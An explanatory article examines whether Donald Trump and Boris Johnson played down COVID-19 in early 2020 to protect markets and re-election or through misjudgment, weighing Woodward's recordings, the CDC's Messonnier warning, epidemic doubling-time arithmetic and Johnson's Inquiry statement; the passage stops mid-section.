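# Economic and electoral incentives for political leaders to downplay COVID-19 in early 2020

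## The outbreak and the public reassurances of early 2020

COVID-19, the respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, was first noticed as a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. By the end of March 2020 it had reached nearly 200 countries and territories, and many governments had ordered whole populations to stay at home. In the weeks before those orders, some heads of government told the public that the virus was mild or under control, while some of their own advisers expected very large losses. Why they did so is still disputed, and much of the dispute is about who knew what and when. They may have been protecting share prices and their own re-election, they may have misread the danger, or they may have judged, perhaps rightly, that the public needed calm.

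### From Wuhan to the first national lockdowns

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, when its China office found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission. According to the revised timeline in WHO (2020), WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January, asked again the next day, and received some on 3 January. The usual account, that China notified WHO on 31 December, overstates how directly WHO was told. That account appears in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of the first estimates of how the virus spread, and WHO (2020) originally wrote that the commission had "reported" the cluster.

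For the next three weeks nobody outside China could be sure that the virus passed easily between people. On 14 January WHO relayed a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that it spread between people. A week later WHO's regional office said it was very clear that at least some of this spread was happening. China locked down Hubei, the province around Wuhan, on 23 and 24 January. A WHO committee of 15 experts met that week and split evenly on whether to call an international emergency, partly because the rules allowed only a yes or a no. The committee met again on 30 January and advised declaring one, which WHO's Director-General did that day. Outside China there were then 98 known cases, in 18 countries, and no deaths.

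Authorities in northern Italy locked down several towns and closed universities on 22 and 23 February. National lockdowns (legal orders to stay at home except for listed purposes) followed in March, including Britain's on 23 March. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that Italy had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths when it locked down on 9 March, while India had 434 cases and no deaths when it did so on 24 March.

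On 24 February, the day after the Italian closures, US President Donald Trump tweeted that the virus was "very much under control" and that the stock market was "starting to look very good to me!" He asked Congress for $1.25 billion in emergency aid the same day, according to Greenberg's (2020) PolitiFact fact-check, *McEnany says Trump never downplayed the virus*. Also on 24 February, the leaders of a joint WHO-China mission warned that much of the world was not ready, "in mindset and materially", for the kind of measures China had used.

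On 3 March, British Prime Minister Boris Johnson said in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that COVID-19 would be "a mild disease" for "the overwhelming majority" of those who caught it, and that most people should go about their "business as usual". He also said that more British cases were highly likely. Two weeks later, in a further *Prime Minister's statement* (2020), he called the disease "so dangerous and so infectious" that it would overwhelm any health system in the world without drastic measures.

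Between 3 and 17 March, the number of people infected rose and the share of infections that governments could detect changed, but the virus was no more dangerous to those who caught it later.

### How small numbers become large ones

An epidemic grows exponentially in its early phase. Each infected person infects more than one other, so new infections rise in proportion to existing ones. The doubling time is the simplest measure of the speed. If 100 people carry the virus today and the total doubles every three days, the total after *t* days is 100 × 2^(*t*/3), which is about 500 after one week and about 64,500 after four.

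| Days from the start | Infections, doubling every 3 days | Infections, doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | about 500 | about 220 |
| 14 | about 2,500 | about 500 |
| 21 | 12,800 | about 1,130 |
| 28 | about 64,500 | about 2,540 |

The two columns are hard to tell apart in the first week, particularly with patchy data, but by the fourth week they differ by a factor of 25. In early 2020 experts did not agree on the doubling time. *Early Insights* collected published estimates ranging from 2.3 to 7.4 days. Under the formula, the same 100 infections would become about 460,000 after four weeks with the shorter doubling time, or about 1,400 with the longer one.

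Britain's advisers were working near the slow end of that range. SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, held to a consensus doubling time of five to six days until about 20 March, when two separate analyses pointed to three days, according to Pellis and colleagues. Pellis and colleagues estimated that European epidemics doubled about every three days on average before anyone tried to slow them, with countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days.

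The difference between a doubling time of five days and one of three was large enough to upset hospital planning. On 18 March Johnson received a paper on London's hospitals from Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, later summarised by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). London had 800 intensive-care beds, and more than 100 already held COVID-19 patients. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings. At five days each that is 15 days, the figure in the paper, but at three days each it is nine. Two days later the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, estimated in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. It thought London was very likely to run out of beds by the end of the month, even if ministers acted that same day.

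Whitty told the Inquiry that ministers had grasped in February how enormous the pandemic could be, but that many had not understood how fast small numbers turn into large ones, ITV News' *'UK was woefully unprepared'* (2023) reported. He found this surprising in a system full of people trained in economics. In his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he recalled that Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths by around 12 March. Such totals do not look like an emergency to anyone who overlooks how fast they are growing.

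### Why waiting looked free

Poor intuition was only part of the trouble. Even a leader who understood the arithmetic perfectly was looking at old figures.

A person who catches the virus feels nothing for several days. If a country tests mainly people in hospital, as Britain did from 13 March, the infection enters the statistics only when that person becomes ill enough to be admitted. Pellis and colleagues put the usual gap between infection and detection at nine days or more, long enough at their growth rate for infections to double three times. In the table, there are about 64,500 infections on day 28, but a government nine days behind sees the total for day 19, which is about 8,000. If a perfect lockdown stopped all transmission that evening, the count would still climb eightfold over the next nine days, and the lockdown would seem to anyone watching the count to have failed.

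Demand for intensive care lags further. SPI-M-O estimated that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. Around the same time, House and Hall wrote in *UK predictions for SAGE* that the health service would be overwhelmed in ten days at the current rate, and that the effect of the measures already in force was not yet visible. If a government waited for proof that its mild measures were too weak, hospitals would run out of beds before it had that proof.

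Many infections were never counted, although the reasoning above assumes that all of them eventually were. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* estimates that surveillance in Europe and the United States was detecting only 1 to 4 of every 100 infections by early March. If that rate held for Britain a few days later, its 590 reported cases represented roughly 15,000 to 59,000 infections. In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) concluded that over about a month the country may have detected fewer than a tenth of even the symptomatic infections acquired locally. These model estimates have wide ranges, but both indicate that surveillance missed most infections. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* explains that American systems for tracking respiratory illness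 detected nothing unusual at first because winter influenza masked the new disease.

Closing schools and restaurants costs money and loses leaders goodwill the same day, and everybody can see who ordered it. The harm from waiting a week isn't visible until about a month later, when people die, and even then nobody can identify the particular people who would have lived if the closures had come sooner.

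*The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* (Dye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) found that European countries locked down an average of nine days after their first death, long enough for a typical epidemic to grow more than tenfold. Countries that locked down earlier in their epidemics had fewer deaths, though not slower initial growth. This is a correlation, and the study leaves out factors such as age structure and the quality of care. For Britain, Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's findings on political decisions, cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a cut of 48%. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object to this as speculative modelling presented as settled fact. They are right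 that nobody can observe the number, but infections were doubling so fast that it is much harder to doubt that a week mattered.

### Downplaying, error and delay

"He said it was under control", "he lied" and "he did nothing" are separate charges, and each needs its own evidence, though one is easily taken to imply the next.

Downplaying means telling the public that a danger is smaller than the speaker's own information suggests. Showing it requires both the public statement and a record of what the speaker believed or had heard beforehand. Private remarks are the best evidence, which is why Trump's recorded interviews with the journalist Bob Woodward matter so much. Without such remarks, one can use the advice given to a government, but only if it reached the leader. *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*, from BBC News, reports testimony from Graham Medley, a member of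 SAGE, that it was clear as early as February that the health service would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have been aware of the concern. His testimony is good evidence of what the civil service knew, but weaker evidence of what the Prime Minister knew.

Johnson's "mild disease" is hard to classify as downplaying because COVID-19 was mild for most people who caught it. But a disease that kills 1% of those it infects would kill more than half a million people if it infected 80% of a country of 67 million. Hallett found that all four governments of the United Kingdom knew of a reasonable worst case, the official planning figure for how bad things could plausibly get, in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus. A minister could know this figure without thinking it at all likely. Whether a true statement about the typical patient amounts to downplaying therefore depends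 on how probable the speaker thought the bad outcome was, which official papers seldom record.

When a leader is honestly mistaken, the private record matches the public one, and often the advice was wrong too. A minister who told the public on 18 March that London had 15 days of intensive-care capacity left would have been badly wrong, but would have been repeating what the Chief Medical Officer had just written. A leader's conduct can also be evidence of what he believed. On 3 March, as The Independent's *How Boris Johnson ignored health advice at his peril before Covid-19 diagnosis* recalls, Johnson told reporters that he had shaken hands with everybody at a hospital where he thought there were coronavirus patients. That may have been bravado, but it was an odd thing to do if he privately believed the disease was a serious threat to him. The British Cabinet's records are a fuller test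 of whether the mistake was honest.

Dates can establish delay without knowing what the leader was thinking, by comparing when the case for acting became clear with when the government acted. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* puts the first date at 13 March, by which time it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than previously estimated. Johnson announced advisory restrictions on 16 March, saying "we need to go further" in his *PM statement on coronavirus* (2020), and the lockdown came a week later. The comparison has to use what people could have known at the time, because with hindsight every government was late.

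Downplaying the virus and acting slowly did not always go together. On 30 January Trump announced restrictions on travel from China, which was early action by most standards, and that night he told a rally in Iowa that the virus was "very well under control". Johnson described the danger in stark terms on 17 March, six days before the lockdown.

### Two incentives and three explanations

Leaders had an economic reason to sound calm. When a head of government announces that a dangerous epidemic is coming, investors sell and families cancel holidays within hours, long before the epidemic itself does comparable damage. Leaders might also have had an electoral reason. Voters tend to hold a government responsible for how things are going, and a leader who shuts the economy for a threat that then fades has to explain the damage. The two reasons overlap for anyone who plans to campaign on a strong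 economy, as Trump did, with an election due in November 2020. Johnson had won his election in December 2019 and did not have to face voters again for almost five years. He still offered reassurance, which suggests that an approaching election cannot fully explain why leaders did so.

Leaders may have known the danger was greater than they said and reassured the public to protect markets and their own re-election. They may instead have misjudged the danger, partly because data were slow and they received mistaken advice. Or they may have known a good deal about the danger but played it down because they thought, defensibly or not, that alarm would itself do harm.

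If a leader knew the danger was greater than he said, that would be strong evidence that he did not simply misjudge it. It would not show whether he was protecting his poll numbers or trying to prevent a panic, since he would have said the same things in public for either reason. Incentives can also contribute to a sincere mistake, because people are slow to believe something that would badly hurt their interests if true. A president with a rising stock market and an election in nine months had more reason than most to believe the hopeful estimate.

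## The case that Trump played down the virus to protect markets and his re-election

The evidence of what Donald Trump knew about the virus is unusually good because he discussed it on tape. Bob Woodward, a Washington Post journalist, interviewed him 18 times between December 2019 and July 2020 for the book *Rage* and recorded the interviews with his permission, according to WTTW's *‘Play It Down’* (2020), a CNN report on the book. The recordings are much weaker evidence of why he played the virus down. The claim that he was protecting share prices and his re-election rests mainly on what he said and did when the market fell in late February.

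### What Trump knew and what he told the public

According to Woodward, national security adviser Robert O'Brien told Trump in a top-secret briefing on 28 January 2020 that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. O'Brien's deputy, Matt Pottinger, said it might match the 1918 flu, which killed about 50 million people. Pottinger had also heard that half of those infected in China showed no symptoms. When Woodward asked him in May about O'Brien's warning, Trump first said he did not remember it, then said he was sure O'Brien had given it.

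The earlier of the two recordings in Rev's *Donald Trump & Bob Woodward Covid Conversation Transcript* (2020) dates from 7 February, the day after Trump spoke to Xi Jinping, China's president. Trump told Woodward that people caught the virus by breathing the air, and that it was deadlier than even a severe flu, giving figures of 5% for the virus and 1% or less for flu.

His public remarks in the same weeks were much milder. The remarks in the table come from Greenberg's fact-check, Michigan Public's *Trump Admits Playing Down Coronavirus's Severity, According To New Woodward Book*, transcripts published by The White House (2020) and in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (2020), and Everything Zoomer's *The Latest Blow to Trump’s Presidency* (2020).

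| Date | Setting | What Trump heard or said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Private briefing | Hears that the virus will be the biggest security threat of his presidency | WTTW |
| 30 January | Rally in Iowa | "We have very little problem in this country at this moment" | Greenberg |
| 7 February | Private, recorded | "It's also more deadly than even your strenuous flus" | Rev |
| 10 February | Rally in New Hampshire | In theory, by April, when it warms up, "it miraculously goes away" | Michigan Public |
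| 14 February | Meeting with the Border Patrol Council | About 12 people have it, and "we're in very good shape" | Greenberg |
| 25 February | Business meeting in New Delhi | "a problem that's going to go away" | The White House |
| 26 February | White House news conference | The 15 cases will within days be "down to close to zero" | The American Presidency Project |
| 27 February | White House | "One day it's like a miracle, it will disappear" | Everything Zoomer |
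| 9 March | Twitter | The media and Democrats are inflaming the situation "far beyond what the facts would warrant" | Greenberg |
| 17 March | News conference | Asks people to work at home if possible, and says he felt early on that this was a pandemic | Greenberg |
| 19 March | Private, recorded | "I wanted to always play it down" | Rev |

Trump contradicted himself most plainly about flu. On 7 February he told Woodward that the virus was about five times as deadly as flu. On 26 February he said he had asked doctors whether it was just like flu, and reported that it was "a little bit different", easier in some ways and tougher in others. He may have heard lower estimates in between. In The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference in New Delhi, India* (2020), he put the chance of dying at "1 or 2 percent" to show how much less dangerous the virus was than Ebola. Even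 so, his figure for flu went no higher than 1 percent. But he gave the coronavirus estimate in front of the press, so he did not conceal every unwelcome number.

The 7 February remarks are weaker evidence that Trump expected a large American epidemic. In Michigan Public's *Woodward Addresses Criticism That He Should've Detailed Trump Interviews Earlier* (2020), Woodward says he took them to be about China, since Trump had just spoken to Xi. The United States then had 11 confirmed cases. Trump clearly knew that the disease was deadly and airborne, but his public claim that it was "under control" was about its spread at home. The evidence of what he privately knew about that is the January briefing, which shows what his advisers told him but not what he concluded from it.

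In the 19 March recording, Trump goes further and describes his own conduct. When Woodward asked what had caused his change of tone, Trump said he had always wanted to play the virus down, and still liked doing so, because he did not want to create a panic.

This admission is weaker evidence than most because Trump had a reason to make it. His public position had just changed completely, and saying that he had known all along and kept calm for the country's sake was more flattering than saying that he had misread the danger. He had made a similar claim to reporters two days before. The February recording does not have this problem, since he had no change of tone to explain then.

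### Why share prices mattered to his campaign

Share prices react to bad news within minutes, while official growth and employment figures take weeks or months to reflect it. Trump had long pointed to the stock market as proof that his presidency was working. He tweeted about it more than a dozen times in November 2019 and dropped the subject when prices fell, according to an Associated Press fact-check published in Fortune (2019).

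Trump also planned to run on the economy. Unemployment was around 3.5%, and his acting budget director was forecasting 3% growth for the year. The Washington Post (2020) wrote that the sell-off of 24 February undercut the central message of his re-election campaign.

Trump himself linked the virus to the stock market, and the market to his re-election, at a meeting with Indian business leaders in New Delhi on 25 February. He told them that the virus was going to go away and, in the next sentence, that the market had lost almost 1,000 points the day before. Later in the meeting he predicted that share prices would jump by thousands of points if he won in November, and that there would be "a crash like you've never seen before" if he lost. The audience laughed, and he told them he really meant it.

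Trump had also long believed that upbeat or gloomy messages could move the market, according to Business Insider's *Trump is said to be furious at grim official warnings about coronavirus* (2020). A president who believed this would see a frank warning from a health official as politically damaging, and he could see any resulting drop in the market on television the same afternoon.

### Messonnier's warning and the reaction to it

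The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 1,000 points, or about 3.5%, on Monday 24 February. KGUN 9 (2020) linked the fall to quarantines that were slowing trade in China, South Korea, Japan and Italy. After trading closed that day, Trump posted his tweet about the market looking "very good".

He spoke in New Delhi the following afternoon, when it was about 5 a.m. in Washington. At 11:30 that morning, Nancy Messonnier, who ran the centre for respiratory diseases at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), began a telephone briefing for reporters (Finlay, 2020, *CDC Briefing Update for COVID-19 for Tuesday Feb 25*). According to the transcript, dated the next day, she said the agency now expected the virus to spread within American communities, but did not know when or how many people would fall severely ill (CDC, 2020). She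 listed possible measures, including school closures, online lessons, working from home and cancelled gatherings, and said that disruption to everyday life "may be severe". She also said that she had told her children at breakfast that the family needed to prepare, and had since asked the local school superintendent about plans for closures.

Messonnier said an epidemic could turn out reasonably mild or very severe. The United States had 14 confirmed cases at the time, not counting Americans the government had brought home from abroad. When a reporter remarked on the change of tone, she answered that the CDC had been planning for a severe outbreak for weeks, and that the virus's spread in other countries over the past week had raised its level of concern.

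Share prices fell again that day. The Dow was already down 200 points at 11 a.m., before she began speaking, and lost about 800 over the day, according to AlterNet's *Trump was enraged and wanted to fire the official* (2020), an article hostile to Trump that blames her for the whole drop. On those figures, her remarks probably account for at most 600 points of Tuesday's loss and cannot account for any of Monday's. Badash (2020), in *‘Furious’ Trump ‘unhappy’ with HHS secretary after massive stock market plunge*, put the two-day loss at nearly 2,000 points, enough to wipe out the index's gains for the year.

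That afternoon Larry Kudlow, Trump's economic adviser, said on the business channel CNBC that the country had contained the virus "pretty close to airtight", and that he expected some stumbles in the markets but no economic tragedy, The Daily Beast's *Larry Kudlow Claims America Has ‘Contained’ Coronavirus* reports. He was playing down Messonnier's warning in particular. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Close to airtight’*, he praised health officials for laying out emergency plans but added that this did not mean the plans would take effect. In May he defended the claim in Axios' *Kudlow defends claiming U.S. had coronavirus "contained" in February* (2020), arguing that there had been hardly any cases at the time and that the virus had then spread in ways that virtually no one could have predicted, although Messonnier had predicted, a few hours before his CNBC appearance, that it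 would spread.

Trump's reaction is known only through unnamed sources. Two people familiar with his thinking told the Washington Post that he was angry about the slide in share prices and had told aides not to make any more negative predictions about the virus. Business Insider relayed this on 26 February, along with a White House spokesman's reply that the left and parts of the media were using "fearful rhetoric and palace intrigue" for political ends. In April the Wall Street Journal added that Trump, flying home from India, had threatened to remove Messonnier from her post. According to the Journal, as relayed in The Independent's *Trump threatened to fire top CDC doctor for sounding pandemic alarm*, he was furious with Alex Azar, the health secretary, for letting her scare people and the market. He did not fire her (Panetta, *Trump reportedly threatened to fire a top doctor at the CDC*).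 The New York Times had reported many of the same details, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2020). The reports of his anger about the market deserve some weight because they appeared within a day, long before people were arguing over who was to blame for the time lost in February.

Trump landed at sunrise on Wednesday 26 February and tweeted that he would hold a news conference. A few hours before it began, his communications staff still did not know where or how it would take place, according to a Politico report quoted in KFF Health News' *Trump Downplays Americans’ Coronavirus Risk*. The White House had denied that day that it would appoint a coordinator, but at the news conference Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response. Azar remained head of the task force.

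Reporters asked Trump whether he agreed with the CDC that the virus would inevitably spread. He said he did not think it was inevitable, then that it probably would spread, then that it possibly would. He blamed the market's losses partly on the virus and partly on the Democratic candidates' debate the night before, and predicted a boom once he had won the election. Another reporter raised claims that the CDC was exaggerating the threat to hurt him. After some confusion over who was making these claims, Trump said he agreed and wanted it to stop, but he then blamed Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, rather than anyone at the CDC. Minutes after he finished, the CDC announced a case in California in a person with no relevant travel and no known contact with another patient, according to CBS News' *Trump taps Pence to head up coronavirus outbreak response* (2020).

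Share prices seem to have influenced Trump in March as well. On 9 March he flew back to Washington from fundraising events in Florida while the televisions on Air Force One showed the worst single day for stocks since the 2008 financial crisis. *Aboard the Air Force One flight that shook Trump into action* (Sink, Mohsin and colleagues, 2020) presents that flight as the moment he grasped the scale of the outbreak. The same day he held a briefing on measures to contain the virus and soften the economic blow, including a payroll tax cut (Rev, *Donald Trump, Mike Pence, and Coronavirus Task Force Transcript March 9*, 2020). Cases were also rising quickly that week, which could have changed his mind too. He still continued to offer reassurance, saying the day after the crash that the virus effort was "working out very smoothly" (Factba.se, *Remarks*, 2020).

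O'Brien had warned Trump in private that the virus was a grave threat. Four weeks later, Messonnier gave the public a more cautious version of the same warning. If the reporting is right, Trump wanted to get rid of her for it, in large part because the market fell.

### Testing the motive

Trump said he played down the virus to avoid causing panic. When Woodward's recordings came out in September 2020, he called himself "a cheerleader for this country" and said he did not want people to be frightened. The next day he told reporters he had wanted to show confidence and strength. He had raised the concern about panic publicly before he gave Woodward this explanation, at the 26 February news conference, where he accused Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, of trying to create a panic and said there was no reason for one.

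Trump's explanation that he was trying to avoid a panic does not rule out the market motive, and may even include it. Panic can spread among investors as well as shoppers, so he could have been telling the truth and still have wanted to stop frightened people from selling their shares. The Washington Times (2020) described the same news conference as partly an attempt to defuse panic on Wall Street.

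The restrictions on travel from China are harder to explain if Trump put markets first. Greenberg dates the announcement to 30 January, but WTTW puts it three days after the O'Brien briefing, which would be 31 January. The United States had only a handful of known cases, and China was a major trading partner with which Trump had just made a deal he liked to boast about. He said afterwards that some people had called him a racist for the decision.

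Trump could close the border without telling Americans that they were in danger, however, and doing so let him tell them that they were safe. "We pretty much shut it down coming in from China," he said on 2 February, and at the end of the month he was still citing the restrictions as the reason the country had so few cases. The policy is also weaker evidence of his own judgment than he later suggested. He claimed that he alone had backed it, but Woodward reports that his national security team proposed it.

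His defenders also point out that health officials sounded calm in February, but WHYY's *As Trump played down coronavirus, health experts’ alarm grew* (2020) shows how much these officials hedged. USA Today ran a 17 February interview with Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, under a headline calling the risk "minuscule". In it, Fauci warned that there would be a problem if testing in five cities found the virus spreading undetected, and a day later he said that nobody could tell how large the outbreak would become. Azar said on 26 February that the immediate risk to the public was low, but added that it could change quickly and that more cases were coming.

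The officials were describing the risk on the day they spoke, while Trump was predicting that the virus would disappear. An epidemic that doubles every few days can pose a low risk today and cause a disaster next month, so their statements do very little to justify his predictions. Fauci was inconsistent about Trump's statements. He told Fox News in September that he had no sense that Trump had distorted anything, but then told MSNBC that at times he had described a serious problem while the president was saying it would disappear.

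Trump began playing down the virus before stock prices fell, so the fall cannot have been his original reason. He tweeted on 24 January, a month before the crash, that it would "all work out well", and in early April, well after the crash, he was still saying that the virus was going away. Falling prices may explain why he turned on officials who did not play down the virus.

A more serious objection to the re-election motive is that voting was more than eight months away. If Trump fully believed O'Brien, he had to expect that the epidemic would be impossible to hide long before November, and that voters would remember his promises. Playing it down would have kept share prices higher for a few weeks but put the election at risk, which he went on to lose. A calculating politician who was sure of the danger would have done better to announce it early and take credit for the response.

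The motive makes more sense if Trump was not sure that O'Brien was right about the virus. On 10 February he told a rally that warm weather might end the outbreak by April. He may have held on to that hope, and resented anybody who spoiled it, because he badly wanted O'Brien to be wrong. His conduct on testing fits this explanation better than the idea that he knew the worst and was only keeping the public calm, since he would then have had every reason to prepare hard behind the scenes. When a reporter said on 26 February that the country had tested fewer than 500 people while other countries had tested tens of thousands, he replied that it was testing everybody it needed to. Faulty CDC test kits were part of the reason for the low number, but he did not sound worried about it.

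Trump mentions neither the market nor the election in the excerpts from 7 February and 19 March that Rev transcribed. The most direct statement of an electoral motive comes from Fauci, who according to Woodward told an associate that Trump's "sole purpose is to get reelected". That account is second-hand, it gives only one official's opinion of Trump's motives, and Fauci said he did not recall making the remark. The evidence for a market motive is stronger, because Trump talked about share prices constantly and several newspapers reported his anger when they fell. But those reports mostly concern how he treated officials who gave warnings, and they are weaker evidence of why he had been reassuring the public since January.

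## The case that the British government misjudged the danger

Boris Johnson had won an election in December 2019, so he had a much weaker electoral motive than Trump to downplay the virus. He says he offered reassurance because he misjudged the danger. Johnson (2023), in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his government "vastly underestimated the risks" in the early weeks and was "far too complacent" about what might happen.

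That explanation suits Johnson, because he was writing in August 2023 for an inquiry into his own conduct, and people forgive a mistake more readily than a lie. Trump had the opposite incentive in March 2020, since he looked better if he had known about the danger all along. The most useful parts of Johnson's statement are the minutes, briefings and emails he quotes, because officials wrote them before anyone knew how the epidemic would turn out.

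### The memory of earlier scares

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, first raised the virus with Johnson in early January, as they walked through the House of Commons lobby. Hancock said he was a bit worried about it. Johnson answered that he understood the concern but saw no reason to panic.

Johnson thought he had seen this kind of scare before. In the late 1990s, he recalls, he wrote a great deal about BSE (mad cow disease), a brain disease of cattle that can pass to people who eat infected beef. A government medical officer had warned that Britain would need hospices on every corner for the human victims. In the end few people fell ill, but the livestock industry suffered what he calls "colossal damage". As Mayor of London he also faced a bird flu scare, which he thought exaggerated. He seems to have concluded that alarm can do a country more harm than the disease itself. He does not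 mention whether politicians were blamed for those alarms.

The WHO's emergency declaration of 30 January did not worry him much either. He counted five others since 2009, for swine flu, polio, Ebola (twice) and Zika, and none had had a major impact on Britain.

The Cabinet met in Sunderland the next day. Hancock reported two confirmed cases in Britain, and 9,700 cases and 213 deaths in China. He said the virus spread about as readily as SARS, an earlier coronavirus that had barely affected Britain, but killed a much smaller share of the people it infected, about 2%. Johnson found the comparison with SARS reassuring, though he now concedes that 2% of a very large number is itself a very large number. Summing up, he told ministers that the government's tone should be reassuring, and the minutes record him saying "People should not panic".

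His briefing for that meeting, however, included an estimate by Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, that the reasonable worst case had about a 10% chance of happening. Officials advised the government to start preparing for it.

Johnson later called his reasoning "fallacious inductive logic". He had assumed that because earlier scares from Asia had turned out all right, this one would too. This was a better way to estimate the odds than he suggests. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb for the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds two imaginary cases to the record, one in which it happened and one in which it didn't. Five emergencies with no serious harm to Britain then imply a chance of 1 in 7, or about 14%, that the sixth would do serious harm. The exact figure is unreliable because polio and Zika are so unlike COVID-19. Still, someone who reasoned carefully from the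 earlier scares could have reached an estimate close to Whitty's 10%.

Johnson went wrong in treating a small probability as a reason to relax. Four weeks after the Sunderland meeting, officials told him that up to 520,000 people could die in the reasonable worst case. A 10% chance of that many deaths gives

0.10 × 520,000 = 52,000 expected deaths.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a probability from 31 January with a death toll from 28 February and leaves out every outcome except the worst case. An expected loss of 52,000 lives justifies a great deal of cheap preparation, even though a minister who told people not to panic would have looked sensible nine times out of ten. Ministers did not need to think the worst case likely to take the steps Johnson now describes. He says that with a proper understanding of the virus he would immediately have stocked protective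 equipment, checked that Public Health England could diagnose the disease, started the race for a vaccine and begun to get the public used to the idea of restrictions.

### February: the same message in private and in public

On 3 February Johnson gave a speech at Greenwich about Britain's trade after Brexit. He warned that new diseases such as coronavirus might set off panic and a desire to close markets out of proportion to the medical danger, causing needless economic damage. Three days earlier he had told his Cabinet that people should not panic, so his public message was consistent with what he told ministers.

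The Cabinet discussed the virus at greater length on 14 February. According to the minutes Johnson quotes, he told ministers that the country had to be ready for the situation to get worse. He also thought that public messages had struck the right balance between preparing people and not alarming them unnecessarily.

Whitty then said that an epidemic in Britain could peak after six weeks to two and a half months. Nobody would be immune and there was no vaccine. The virus might die out as the seasons changed, but if it did not, he expected up to half the population to have symptoms. He added that everyone in Britain who had caught it so far had moderate or mild symptoms. Johnson doubts that Whitty meant this to reassure anyone, but took it as "a crumb of comfort".

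In mid-February, Hancock asked his fellow ministers to be careful about what they said, because much of what Whitty had told them was not public. Whitty had called the scale of an epidemic difficult to predict, and withholding an uncertain forecast is less serious than telling people that the danger is small. Even so, most voters would have been startled to learn that half of them might fall ill by the summer.

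Eleven days later the virus was not on the Cabinet's agenda, although Italy had just locked down several towns. Hancock raised it anyway and warned that if cases kept rising around the world, Britain would not be able to keep its own to a handful. Johnson closed the discussion by saying it was encouraging that new cases in China were falling. In his statement he says the omission from the agenda showed how focused the government was on other things, but a few paragraphs later he denies that other things distracted him.

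The opposition was not pressing Johnson either. He points out that nobody asked him about the virus at Prime Minister's Questions on 29 January or 5 February, and says there was no "loud klaxon of scientific alarm" at the heart of government. Medley testified that the threat to the health service was clear in February, which suggests that some of the scientists were alarmed. Their alarm may not have reached Johnson, or it may have reached him as a 10% figure in a briefing note.

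### From 520,000 deaths to "extremely well prepared"

Johnson says that by the last week of February he had a gut feeling that Britain faced "a really alarming problem". He asked to chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee. Hancock had chaired every COBR meeting on the virus until then. Stuart Glassborow, one of Johnson's private secretaries, replied that Johnson could chair the next one "to signal your active involvement", but proposed that Hancock then take over again.

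On 28 February, the day of the first British death, Whitty met Johnson in the Cabinet Room and explained what lockdowns could do and how they would harm education, jobs and mental health. Nobody has found any notes of the meeting. Johnson says he remembers it vividly, but he places it on a Saturday, and 28 February was a Friday.

That night he received a briefing from Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit. She wrote that the virus could become a once-in-a-generation event. In the reasonable worst case, about half the population would fall ill, many of them mildly, and up to 520,000 people could die. She stressed that these were planning figures, not predictions. She compared the worst case to a severe flu pandemic and added that it might well be less severe.

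The comparison confused Johnson. He recalls asking his team whether the country faced half a million deaths or a bad flu epidemic, and says no one seemed sure.

The flu comparison and the death toll described the same event, because Hammond had taken the 520,000 deaths from the government's existing assumptions about a severe flu pandemic. Johnson seems to have understood "flu" to mean an ordinary bad winter. If his memory is right, he finished the most frightening document he had yet received without realizing how serious it was. That is good evidence that he misunderstood the danger, though it reflects poorly on him, since Whitty was on a call with him the next day and could have quickly cleared up the confusion.

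On 1 March Johnson visited the Royal Free Hospital in London and shook hands with staff and some patients. These are probably the handshakes he described to reporters two days later. He shook hands less than 48 hours after reading Hammond's briefing, which suggests that he had not taken in the figure of 520,000. He says the government was then advising people to do little more than wash their hands, and that it was not clear whether they should avoid physical contact.

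Johnson's other visit that day, to Public Health England's laboratories at Colindale in north London, is harder to explain as a mistake. He went to see how staff were tracking the virus. He writes that he did his best to sound reassuring in a clip for the news, but had "the impression of considerable uncertainty about the disease and how to track it". The next day Whitty told COBR that contact tracers had failed to find the source of the two latest British cases. On 3 March Johnson told a press conference that Britain had "fantastic testing systems and fantastic surveillance of the spread of disease" and was "extremely well prepared".

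Johnson maintains that "extremely well prepared" reflected his understanding at the time. That may be true of preparedness in general, but it is hard to believe about surveillance, given his own account of what he noticed at Colindale two days before. His praise for surveillance is the clearest case of downplaying in the British record.

He did not keep it up for long. On 10 March he read that 8% of those diagnosed with the virus in Lombardy, in northern Italy, had died, apparently because the population there was old, and he noted that Britain's was old too. On 12 March, 13 days after he first saw the figure of 520,000, he told the country that comparisons with seasonal flu were wrong and that many more families would lose loved ones before their time. Trump made a comparable change of tone about seven weeks after O'Brien's warning.

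### The advice not to act too early

Johnson's main defence for the weeks before the lockdown is that his scientists told him to wait, and the documents he quotes support this. Patrick Vallance, who appears in the table, was the government's Chief Scientific Adviser.

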